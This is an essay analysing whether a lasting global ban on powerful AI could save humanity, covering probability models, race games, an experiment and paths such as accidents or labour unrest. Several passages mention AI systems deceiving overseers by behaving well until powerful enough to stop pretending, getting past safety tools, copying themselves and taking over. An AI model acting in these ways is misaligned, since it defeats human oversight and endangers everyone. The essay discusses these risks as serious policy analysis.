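# The cultural-plateau survival story: could humanity ban dangerously powerful AI?

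## What is the cultural-plateau story, and how much could a ban add to humanity's chances?

The cultural plateau is a scenario in which humanity survives because it bans the research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy it, and the ban lasts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe it in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) as one of four "survival stories", or scenarios in which AI does not destroy humanity. They see serious obstacles to such a ban but don't rule it out, and they offer a way to calculate how much it would matter.

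### Two premises and four ways out

The argument that AI will destroy humanity has two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful. The second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one premise, and each survival story is a way of doing so.

In two of the stories, premise one is false. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent researchers from making AI extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, researchers might well succeed if they tried, but humanity bans the attempt. In the other two stories, AI does become extremely powerful, but premise two is false. Under alignment, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. The systems need not be benevolent; they could, for example, be interested only in abstruse mathematics. Under oversight, some systems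 do aim to destroy humanity, but humans reliably detect and disable them.

A ban has two advantages over the other survival stories. It could work even if dangerously powerful AI is scientifically possible, and nobody would have to work out how to control a system stronger than its makers, because no such system would exist. The difficulty is getting governments to agree. They would have to believe in the danger, give up the rewards and overcome a race in which each fears that its rivals will carry on.

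Most earlier writing on the subject worked in the opposite direction. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for instance, sets out premises that together lead to catastrophe and assesses how likely each one is. Readers of such arguments often reply that the catastrophe sounds speculative. Cappelen and colleagues respond that anyone who expects humanity to survive must also be relying on some account of how, usually an unstated one, and that this account may be just as speculative. They think this puts the burden of proof on the sceptic about AI risk. Leonard Dung's commentary, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, concludes instead that neither side may treat its own view as the default. Dung's reading seems safer, since changing the order of the questions cannot by itself settle who has the burden of proof. But the change is useful for thinking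 about a ban. People can easily assume, without noticing, that "surely we would stop if it got dangerous", and the survival-story method makes them estimate how likely that is.

### What counts as survival, and what counts as a ban

"Not surviving" here includes extinction, near-extinction, in which the human population shrinks drastically over thousands of years, and loss of autonomy, in which AI becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. It doesn't include loss of control alone. If AI systems held political power over humanity but people kept a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, Cappelen and colleagues would call that survival. Their figures therefore leave out the benefit of a ban in preventing that outcome, and a reader who considers government by machines a disaster in itself should value a ban more highly than the figures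 suggest.

In another commentary, Kate Vredenburgh points to a different omission, a world in which people survive and keep their autonomy but have unacceptably low wellbeing because AI systems have taken most of the resources. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge this omission in a December 2025 reply to their critics, but they doubt that it changes much. They argue that if AI competed hard enough for resources to push people down to subsistence, it would have the same reason to push them below it.

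The time frame is a few thousand years. "Extremely powerful" AI means AI capable of threatening survival in the sense above. It need not be superhumanly intelligent. Millions of roughly human-level AI systems running large parts of the economy and the weapons systems might be enough. The reply to Vredenburgh broadens the definition to include fairly weak systems that cause extinction over several centuries. A ban only on machines smarter than any human could therefore leave the danger in place, and would not be a cultural plateau.

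The long horizon also makes the idea demanding. A halt counts as a cultural plateau only if it lasts for thousands of years and forbids research that improves AI capabilities. A five-year pause does not qualify, nor does a treaty that collapses after a century. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the ban must be an equilibrium, a situation that lasts because no party gains by changing its own conduct alone. The exact scope of the ban remains open, and it could cover anything from human-level AI to machine learning as a whole.

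Some arithmetic gives a sense of the standard. Suppose a ban runs the same small risk of collapse every year. For even odds of lasting 2,000 years, that risk can be no higher than about 1 in 2,900. Cappelen and colleagues use reasoning of this kind against oversight, where small dangers pile up over the centuries until failure becomes likely, and it weighs on a ban too. (A ban that lapses may still have bought time for work on alignment and oversight. In their scheme that benefit would show up as better odds for those two stories, and the ban itself would count as a failure.)

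### What a ban is worth in the model

To estimate P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, Cappelen and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" picture from accident prevention. Each survival story is a slice of cheese, and disaster happens only if it finds a hole in every slice. They also describe it as a series of biased coins. Humanity tosses the first, and heads means survival. Tails means tossing the next, and four tails in a row mean destruction. In symbols, with T for technical plateau, C for cultural plateau, A for alignment and O for oversight:

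P(doom) = P(not T) × P(not C, given not T) × P(not A, given not T or C) × P(not O, given not T, C or A)

The second factor is the probability of a lasting ban, given that extremely powerful AI is technically possible. This condition matters because banning research that would have failed anyway adds nothing to humanity's chances.

One of the paper's worked examples is a "cultural plateau fan", who gives technical plateau a chance of 0.05, a ban 0.3, alignment 0.2 and oversight 0.1, each on the assumption that the stories before it have failed. P(doom) is the product of the chances of failure, 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, which is 47.88%. If the chance of a ban were zero and the other chances stayed the same, the 0.7 would become 1 and P(doom) would rise to 68.4%. A ban with chance p multiplies P(doom) by 1 − p, whatever the other numbers are. The table repeats this calculation for all five characters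 in the paper.

| Character | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom) if a ban has no chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.88% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.61% | 72.9% |

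The chance of a ban halves the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk of destruction but cuts the pessimist's by only a tenth. In percentage points, though, the pessimist's estimate falls slightly more (7.3 against 6.25), because the pessimist expects so little else to prevent destruction. The strong optimist thinks a ban is almost certain, yet it lowers their estimate by less than a tenth of a point. How much a ban could add therefore depends on one's view of alignment and oversight at least as much as on the odds of a ban.

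These characters are illustrations. Cappelen and colleagues endorse none of them and give no estimate of their own for a ban. They do assert that P(doom) is significant, "say at least 5%", and that the strong optimist's confidence is misplaced given the difficulties each story faces. On this basis, Rory Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the paper needs to show only that near-certainty in any single story is unreasonable. Even someone who puts survival through either kind of plateau at 80% leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, and must then be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep P(doom) under 5%.

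The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist, who says only that each story has a chance between 0.05 and 0.25, and it puts the resulting P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, which is the chance that all four stories fail if each has a 0.75 chance of failing. The 24% figure would be right if the range ran up to 0.3.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay replying to a philosophy blogger, lists five things that must happen for a shutdown to save humanity. The AI has to be scary, people have to notice, they have to band together against it, they have to win, and they then have to maintain a more or less permanent ban on a technology that already exists. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the total is about 33%. But the same essay criticizes multiplying stages this way, arguing that anyone can reach a low number by splitting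 a question into enough pieces. Although the 33% is not a measured probability, the list is a fair reason to avoid easy confidence in a ban.

### Missing layers and tangled layers

Dung's main objection is that the four stories may not be the only ones. For example, there could be many superhuman AI systems, many of them hostile to human aims and none under human control, where each keeps the others from taking over. There is no plateau, alignment, or oversight in any ordinary sense, but humanity survives for roughly the same reason that no single person has yet managed to destroy it. Leaving out stories of this kind makes the estimate of P(doom) too high, so the method gives an upper bound. Dung argues that adding an "other" category does not help, because nobody can judge the likelihood of scenarios they have not thought of. Arguments that list routes to destruction also miss some routes,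 so they give a lower bound. Dung would use both methods together, and if the lower bound came out above the upper bound, would take that as proof that one of the estimates was wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this. They are happy to add the many-AI scenario as a fifth story, and they agree "in principle" that their model gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the overestimate is very large. They compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has probably covered the likely reasons for staying away. But this comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is. Hosts know from experience why guests usually fail to turn up, whereas nobody has experience of species living alongside extremely powerful AI.

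The objection lowers the value of a ban. A fifth story with a 50% chance would halve both of the cultural plateau fan's estimates of the danger, to about 24% with the ban and 34% without. The ban would still remove three tenths of the danger, but that would be 10 percentage points instead of 20.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, worries that the layers depend on one another. Grossi grants that the formula allows for this, because each factor is conditional on the earlier failures, but sees a problem in how people choose the numbers. Someone with no idea about any of the stories might give each a 50% chance and arrive at a P(doom) of 6.25%. But other AI would probably do much of the work of overseeing powerful AI, and that kind of oversight fails if alignment has failed. If it accounted for half the chance of successful oversight, that chance drops from 50% to 25%, and P(doom) rises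 to 9.375%. Grossi then counts a ban as a crude form of oversight that has also failed by the last stage, and reaches 10.4%. The exact figures depend on assigning equal probabilities under ignorance, a principle Grossi admits is controversial. The direction of the change is still convincing, because oversight is less likely than average to succeed where alignment has failed.

Grossi's criticism is harsher than Dung's on the subject of unlisted stories. If "other" gets a 50% chance, the 6.25% P(doom) falls to 3.125%. If "other" turns out to contain four stories, each with a 50% chance, it falls to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many stories "other" contains, Grossi concludes that P(doom) probably has no defensible value or even range, except relative to some assumption about what those stories are.

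Grossi's remaining point is the most relevant to a ban, because it challenges the rule that a ban multiplies P(doom) by 1 − p. The rule assumes that a failed attempt at a ban leaves the later layers unchanged, but it might weaken them. Suppose an accident frightens people into a ban and funding for AI research dries up, but a powerful system still emerges, more slowly and mostly by improving itself. The people overseeing it would then have only outdated methods. Grossi sees a precedent in nuclear power, where the retreat after major accidents arguably left the world running older and less safe reactors. Grossi also imagines an AI that learns from the historical record that humanity tried to prevent its existence, and so treats humanity as a threat. This idea is much more speculative and borrows from an internet thought experiment about a vengeful machine god.

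On the cultural plateau fan's estimates, attempting a ban lowers P(doom) even if failure would destroy every hope of alignment and oversight. P(doom) would then be 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, compared with 68.4% with no attempt. The alignment fan has more to lose, because that character puts the chance that alignment and oversight both fail at 30%. An attempt with a 20% chance of success stops being worthwhile if its failure would push that figure above 37.5%. If the ban has only a 5% chance of success, the limit drops to just under 32%, so quite a small setback to safety research would cancel the benefit. A failed ban could also help safety research, since in Grossi's own scenario it delays the dangerous system, and researchers who kept their funding could use the extra years.

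## Why might states and companies fail to agree on a ban?

A ban can protect humanity only if the people with the power to impose one want it and trust each other to comply with it. Cappelen and colleagues see three challenges: the world does not agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, governments and companies have strong reasons to build it anyway, and they are in a race that none of them can end by stopping alone. These challenges are connected, because how hard it is to end the race depends largely on how dangerous each racer thinks AI is.

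### Disbelief, temptation and rivalry

To illustrate the lack of consensus, Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei pointed out that industries gave up short-term profits during the world wars because they understood that there was an emergency. "Right now, we don't have an emergency," Amodei said, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". Decision-makers who see it that way have little reason to ban anything. (An accident could supply the missing emergency, which is one route to a ban that Cappelen and colleagues consider.)

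Building AI is tempting because it has many commercial uses and because engineers want to make more powerful systems for their own sake. The temptation grows over time, and resisting further development gets harder as AI spreads through private life, culture and the economy. Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return", at which society depends on AI so deeply that rolling it back becomes very hard.

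If existing AI systems are safe to keep, a ban could apply only to stronger ones. A hospital that relies on today's AI could then keep using it. But a ban would have to remove existing systems if they were dangerous, even if they already ran much of the economy.

The remaining challenge is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all parties held back, but each has reason not to. A developer that succeeds keeps the rewards, while the whole world bears the risk. If one developer stops, its rivals still create that risk. So states and companies could all agree that powerful AI is too dangerous and still fail to ban it.

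Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a ban is possible only if the relevant decision-makers are convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that its risks outweigh its benefits, and can coordinate well enough to overcome the race to develop AI.

### A race between two states

People who think coordination is hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though they would rather both halt than both race. More hopeful writers describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races. An example with invented numbers shows how the same race can be either.

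Two states each choose whether to race or halt. If both halt, each gets 0. A state that races alone gains 10, and the state left behind loses 20. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each racer also adds some probability of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100, so two racers create twice the risk of one. The table gives the expected results.

| Risk added by each racer | Lone racer | State left behind | Each state if both race | Type of game |
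|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | −25 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −5 | −35 | −30 | Trust dilemma |
| 25% | −15 | −45 | −50 | Halting is best whatever the other does |

At 5%, a state that races gets 5 instead of 0 if its rival halts, and −10 instead of −25 if its rival races. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had both halted. Above 10%, a state does better to halt if its rival halts, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race. At 15%, for example, racing against a rival that races gets it −30 instead of −35. Above 20%, halting is better whatever the rival does.

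Within the trust dilemma, a state also needs less trust in its rival to halt when the danger is greater. If each racer adds a 12% risk, a state should halt only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. At 15% it needs to be 50% sure, and at 18% only 20% sure.

Now suppose the two states disagree about the danger, with one putting it at 5% and the other at 15%. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state would keep to a joint halt, but it knows its rival won't halt, so it races too. If it put the danger at 25%, it would halt even though its rival raced. Either way there is no ban, however great one state believes the danger to be.

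The less worried state might still sign a treaty, since it values a joint halt (0) above a joint race (−10), but it would then want to cheat. A reliable penalty worth more than 5 would remove the temptation, so enforcement can partly make up for a state's lack of belief in the risk. But the example leaves out the benefits both states could get from AI, such as new medicines. If those benefits were large enough, a state that puts the risk at 5% would not want the treaty.

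### When published models favour restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They start from the premises of those who favor racing. Advocates of an American race expect superintelligence to give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If they are right, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. The state that builds the system could also lose control of it, and the system would be able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the country's democratic institutions. A state that values its survival above all should therefore prefer mutual restraint.

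In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table gives these results only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

This conclusion assumes that states are rational and well informed about superintelligence, which the consensus challenge calls into question. It also assumes that the military advantage would arrive suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. And leaders who expect to control the system themselves may not see concentrated power as a drawback. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build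 one if the United States doesn't, with equally bad results, so it races. The example treats the 20% as fixed, but the case for cooperation depends on being able to lower it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.) Each side initially gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. They then account for the dangers of a race, including war and loss of control, and question whether the winner could dominate the loser, since a rival might stay close behind, steal the leading model or sabotage the project. They therefore lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 and for racing alone to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

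The revision changes less than it may seem to. On the revised numbers, a state gains nothing by holding back if its rival does the same, and it loses 1 if the rival races, so even slight doubt that the rival will hold back would favour racing. The case against racing therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claims that restraint makes rivals less likely to race and that cooperation has large benefits of its own. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

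Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice more formally. Each of two states decides once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racer's victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The key variable is how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

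- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A large lead also makes it possible that the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it.

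These thresholds look easy to meet, since most people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as a geopolitical victory is good. But both states in the model accept the 15% risk and put the same cost on catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work, and the two-state example above suggests that this is where restraint is most likely to fail. Their "pause" is also more attractive than a permanent ban. It removes the risk of catastrophe, and one of the states still goes on to win. Under a cultural plateau, nobody gets the prize. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.)

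The difference between slowing down and stopping also matters in a model of companies. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means keeping AI capabilities level with safety research. If the risk is low, racing is stable and lasting joint pacing is not. At moderate risk, either can be stable. At high risk, pacing is stable but all-out racing is not.

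In one setting of the model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the disaster risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.5 per unit of time, and racing stops being stable above 1. If safety research slowed almost to nothing, pacing would mean a near-permanent halt, so both thresholds would double, to about 1 and 2.

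Fudenberg and Koh also show why a firm may not want to slow down first. In one example at middling risk, a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Slowing down is less profitable here because the rival races throughout. It could be more profitable if the rival would also pace after catching up. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. These results all assume that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do.

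### How people behaved in an experimental race

In a trust dilemma, two sensible players can still end up racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when caution slows them down. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and unsafe moves also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

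A winner who had played unsafely could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but did not find it. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

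The payoffs make this result more worrying. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the 60% and 90% versions are trust dilemmas. At 60%, two players who are always safe would expect about 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe would expect about 27 each. People still played unsafely more than half the time.

A rival's behaviour mattered more. In one of the researchers' models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. That effect applies to rounds after both players had moved safely, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Both findings come from unplanned analyses. Each player also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people, let alone governments,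 would treat a danger they shared with their rival.

### The challenges in practice

Public concern about AI is widespread, at least in the United States. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But someone who is somewhat concerned may think the risk is only 5%, and polls of Americans don't measure opinion in China.

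Amodei's own message has changed too. On 12 September, he warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). But The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also reported President Trump's complaint that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Cappelen and colleagues' condition concerns decision-makers, and on this evidence one of the most important was not convinced.

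The temptation to build remains strong. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investments. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this plan when it argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Spending on this scale also creates pressure to keep building, because a company that has invested so much needs its sales to grow, and so do the suppliers counting on its money. This is one way a point of no return could approach, even before the rest of society depends on the technology.

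There has been more movement on collective action. In July, as Fudenberg and Koh note, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to support international work on ways to pace AI. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This is evidence against the idea that competitors can never agree on restraint. But endorsing a slower pace is easy, and according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026), it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits.

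One cautious company could do little by itself. Suppose the leading lab paused for six weeks while a rival two weeks behind continued at the same speed. The rival would catch up after two weeks and start advancing the frontier, so the pause would delay progress at the frontier by two weeks instead of six. The pause would achieve more if it persuaded other companies to slow down too.

In 2025, it was unclear whether the United States and China were both racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that year that no such race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. They also cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support in public rhetoric or investment for the view that China was pursuing such a race. Alibaba's roadmap suggests otherwise,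 but it is one company's plan. If each government wrongly believes the other is racing, both may start to race in response, and a trust dilemma then ends as badly as a prisoner's dilemma. Talks could help with a later ban if they corrected such beliefs or brought the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

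## Could accidents or mass job losses bring a ban about?

If decision-makers don't believe in the danger, or don't trust their rivals to stop, something has to change their minds before a ban is possible. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. People could reason their way to a ban, AI systems could talk them into one, or accidents could frighten them into one.

### Three paths to a ban

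On the first path, "sophisticated reflection", the major governments agree on a ban after a long public debate. Leaders might decide that it is wrong to build anything so risky, or those who benefit from the present order might ban AI to protect their own authority. Cappelen and colleagues offer the end of chattel slavery as a precedent. Abolition shows that societies can give up a very profitable practice, but it took generations, and in the United States it took a civil war, whereas a ban on AI would have to be in place before the systems it forbids are built.

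The second path is that future AI systems might have the wisdom that people lack and persuade humanity to stop. Cappelen and colleagues cite Peter Salib, a legal scholar who argued in 2023 that AI systems will not want to improve themselves, since a stronger successor could threaten the system that built it. This path needs fortunate timing, because a system that could persuade every major government to adopt a permanent ban could probably persuade them to do other things too, so it might already be the kind of system that the ban should have prevented.

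The third path is accidents, or "warning shots". An accident could convince people of the danger and help rivals coordinate by creating a "Schelling point", a solution so obvious that the parties can settle on it with little negotiation. If an AI system caused a disaster by copying itself onto other computers, a ban on self-copying systems would be an obvious proposal. In the two-state race described earlier, a disaster that raised both states' estimates of the risk from 5% to 15% would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each state would still need some confidence that its rival would halt. The obvious ban might also be too narrow, because a rule against one capability leaves researchers free to develop others.

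### Which accidents could lead to a ban?

Cappelen and colleagues say an accident would have to be large enough, be clearly caused by an AI system, and be hard to prevent from recurring by adjusting the system. The last two conditions are hard to meet, because people will be tempted to blame human error or to assume that engineers can remove the fault.

Small accidents are likely but change few minds, while an accident big enough to change everyone's mind is unlikely. The chance that each kind of accident brings about a ban is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that a ban follows if it does. The numbers in this table are invented.

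| Accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then leads to a lasting ban | Chance of a ban by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 95% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| Hundreds die | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Hundreds of thousands die | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Half of humanity dies | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |

On these numbers, some accident is almost certain, but the total chance of a ban is only about 4%, mostly from the two middle rows. Someone who thinks accidents make a ban likely must therefore expect either frequent disasters or a public that reacts strongly to fairly small ones.

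Near-accidents might have the same effect without the deaths, if people found out that an AI system had come close to causing a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues also mention that people who want a ban could stage fake accidents. A hoax would be a dangerous basis for a ban that has to last thousands of years, because if the hoax were exposed, real warnings would be easier to dismiss.

### Preventing accidents or making use of them

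Most AI safety research tries to prevent accidents. Cappelen and colleagues use a story called the Crucial Scenario to argue that this has a hidden downside. In 2030, an AI system is about to destroy a small city, but a safety tool stops it. Because the city survives, nobody acts to halt AI development. Companies then build a stronger system that can get past the tool, and in 2040 it destroys humanity. Without the tool, the loss of the city might have led to a ban.

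They want some safety work to shift to "accident leveraging", which means working to turn an accident that does happen into support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing an accident avoids its harm, and any one accident may barely change the chance of a ban. In the table, accident prevention lowers the first column of percentages, and accident leveraging raises the second.

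Safety research that prevents accidents may only slightly reduce the chance of a ban. Suppose it halves the chance of an accident that kills hundreds of thousands, from 5% to 2.5%. The chance of a ban then falls from about 4% to 3%. The cultural plateau fan estimates a 72% chance that alignment and oversight both fail. If the same research lowers that figure to about 71.3%, it makes up for the lost chance of a ban. The Crucial Scenario rules this out by assuming that safety work done in 2030 is useless by 2040. It also assumes that the near-destruction of a city alarms nobody, which is odd given that Cappelen and colleagues think near-accidents might be enough for a ban. The scenario seems to be a better argument for requiring companies to disclose near-accidents than for weakening safety tools.

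The argument also bears on regulation. Under a licensing system, a company needs approval before it releases a product, based partly on tests for dangerous capabilities, while under a liability system it can release the product but has to answer for any damage. Cappelen and colleagues tentatively suggest that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability because it is less likely to prevent accidents. They also want campaigners to blame the whole industry for accidents instead of a few bad actors. These suggestions fit together badly, since a liability case normally singles out one company.

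Vredenburgh's moral objection is that a regulator who leaves safety rules weak, hoping an accident will rally support for a ban, uses the victims as a mere means to help other people. A regulator who keeps the rules weak only to promote economic growth avoids this charge, at least for those who think intended harm is worse than foreseen harm. But then nobody is aiming for an accident of the right size, so humanity's survival depends largely on luck.

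Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred make a similar objection in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They doubt that it is permissible to greatly raise the risk of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them, in the sense of standing by when you are expected to help. They only want to put more effort into what happens afterwards. This answers the objection to campaigning after a disaster, but not to choosing liability over licensing because liability would let more accidents through.

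Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that the strategy would work. If an AI system killed a few people, the companies that profit from AI could call the deaths a glitch and promise a fix. If a system nearly destroyed humanity, it might be too late to regain control. Worst of all, there might be no accident to serve as a warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

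### Airships, reactors and cars

Cappelen and colleagues cite two historical accidents as warning shots that worked, though neither example is as strong as it sounds. They write that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979, even though the accident injured no one.

The Hindenburg, a German airship filled with hydrogen, burned in New Jersey in 1937, and 36 people died. The disaster ended the use of airships as passenger carriers, but aeroplanes were about to replace them anyway. Pan American began flying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. The US Navy went on using airships filled with helium, which doesn't burn, until the early 1960s.

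American nuclear power was in trouble before Three Mile Island. Orders for new reactors had fallen from around 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, as costs rose and demand for electricity fell short of expectations. After the accident, power companies still finished dozens of reactors that were already under construction. Two new reactors began commercial operation in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, though at the existing Vogtle plant rather than one built from scratch. The owner of Palisades, a Michigan plant that closed in 2022, won permission in 2025 to return it to service. In 2024, Constellation Energy announced a plan to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to power Microsoft's data centres.

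Accidents probably made reactors slower and more expensive to build in some countries, but others, including China, kept building them, so even the strongest precedent falls well short of a global ban. Power companies could also burn coal or gas instead, just as travellers could take an aeroplane instead of an airship. A government that gave up extremely powerful AI would have no obvious substitute.

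Cappelen and colleagues themselves give counterexamples. Air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet cars keep getting bigger and governments haven't banned polluting devices in general. When such deaths did lead to action, governments usually changed the product. After the London smog of 1952 killed thousands of people, Parliament restricted smoke from chimneys but let people keep burning smokeless fuel. Countries later removed lead from petrol without banning cars. This supports the claim that an accident with an easy fix won't lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues also admit that none of their successful examples has shaped a technology for anything like a thousand years.

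### Unrest over automation

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead of accidents. They expect that if AI replaces workers quickly, many will be unemployed while they search for new jobs or retrain. Some may not retrain, because they expect AI to take the next job too. The resulting anger could bring labour unions, small businesses and even employers' organisations into a campaign against AI, and labour movements could coordinate the campaign across borders. Companies would also find it harder to dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch.

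The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear slowly, new ones can replace them, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to keep up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income. They consider this "ethically dubious" but better than hoping for accidents, because society generally accepts that firms may replace workers with machines.

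Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan could increase the danger. Skilled people who lose their jobs might be more willing to misuse AI. Unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree on. It could also increase the risk of nuclear war by raising tensions between countries. Workers might not trust a movement that had helped to automate their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some people could speed up automation while others build the coalition against it, but they aren't sure this could work without becoming publicly known, and publishing the idea in a journal has probably made that harder.

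Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it takes many jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need enormous investments, and that investors will want profitable products along the way. That makes early automation likely, but a company could still run its most dangerous systems in-house before selling them.

A labour-led ban could also hold up research on alignment, if workers saw it as a step towards the systems that would replace them. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would allow alignment research to continue while AI capabilities stayed frozen. (They count temporary bans that buy time for such research as successes.)

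Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, for instance, failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry in the nineteenth century. The nearest thing to an exception that Cappelen and colleagues offer is a New Jersey law, still in force, that bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. They trace it to worries about automation, but the law costs the state little, and rivals without such a law gain no military advantage.

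They also doubt that unrest in one country would have much effect in another. Angry American workers have little influence over Chinese policy, and if Europe alone banned AI development, countries that carried on could expect faster economic growth. Sterri and Skjelbred would answer that workers elsewhere could see what was coming and mobilise too. That is possible where unions are free to organise, but it is hard to see independent unions forcing the Chinese government to adopt a ban.

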